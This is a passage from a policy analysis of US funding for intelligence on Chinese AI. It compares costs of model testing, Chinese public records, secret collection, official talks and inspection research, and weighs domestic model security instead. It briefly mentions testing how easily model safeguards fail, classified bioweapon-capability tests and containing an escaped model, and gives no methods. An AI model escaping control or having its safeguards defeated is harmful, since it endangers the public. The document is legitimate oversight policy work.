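The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, about seven times the proposed CAISI budget. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 figures, and the government's temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

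### Which sources deserve more money

Model testing has the clearest cost. The costs below for the other sources are rough. For example, hiring 50 analysts to study Chinese public records would cost about $17 million a year if each cost as much as a CAISI employee in Egan and colleagues' budget.

| Source | Yearly cost | Time to a useful result | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | $10 million to $60 million | Days to weeks | What a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail |
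| Chinese public records | About $17 million for 50 analysts | Days to months | Rules, enforcement and rough computing power |
| Secret collection | Secret | Often years for a new human source | Unreleased models, hidden test results, what leaders hear |
| Regular official talks | Mostly officials' time | Months | Who handles AI in Beijing and what they will discuss |
| Research on inspection methods, followed by an offer | Unknown, plus presidents' time | A year or more | Whether Beijing will accept a real cost |

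Inspection research looks the most neglected. China's acceptance of inspectors would be the most valuable of the possible observations ranked earlier, but Beijing can't accept inspections until someone works out how to do them. The clearest congressional support for this research so far is in the State Department spending bill, which has not become law.

Washington should also spend more on collecting and analyzing public records. They are cheap, and officials can share the results with companies and allies, though they can't establish what the Politburo believes. A dedicated open-source center could employ Chinese-speaking analysts who know AI, keep copies of documents that later disappear, and publish translations. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights vanished from its website within a day, so someone has to monitor such pages. The main argument against a new center is that if it took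 two years to open, it would miss the decisions it was supposed to inform. Washington might therefore do better to add analysts to an existing agency first.

Outsiders can't tell whether secret collection is underfunded. But given the short deadlines, an extra dollar would probably do more good spent on translating and analyzing material agencies already have than on recruiting a new source. CNAS also proposes classified tests of Chinese models at the Energy Department's national laboratories, including tests of whether the models can help users develop biological weapons. The laboratories would write declassified summaries, which could warn companies without exposing secret methods.

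Some spending both improves the hedge and produces information. Egan and colleagues recommend talks with China on how to respond to AI incidents, with officials, academics and companies taking part. They cite a convention on help after nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Such talks could help contain an escaped model, and American participants would learn which Chinese officials could act effectively in an emergency.

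### Spending at home instead

Other critics would put American security first. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased American models. Better security at American companies would protect their lead whether Beijing was serious or indifferent. It would also make a pause safer, because China couldn't catch up by stealing the paused models.

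A researcher at IAPS warns that the United States may need more information from its own developers to manage the risks, because their internal models are ahead of their rivals'. If the first catastrophic accident is likely to involve an unreleased American model, even perfect knowledge of the Politburo's views would do little to prevent it. One remedy the researcher suggests is legal protection for employees who report dangers.

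Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, would focus on regulation at home because they think export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. They describe a June 12, 2026 Commerce Department order requiring Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

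These reasons support spending more on American security and safety, but only weakly support cutting research on China. Much of the domestic work would help under every American strategy, so it wouldn't make findings about Beijing less valuable. The government could also afford both, since even the $59.2 million CAISI budget is small by federal standards.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. CAISI has few people who can test whether a model helps with pathogens, and the same people can test either Chinese or American models. The bill to make CAISI permanent would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire. While the shortage lasts, CAISI should usually test the strongest American models first, because they are likely to reach a dangerous ability months before Chinese models do.
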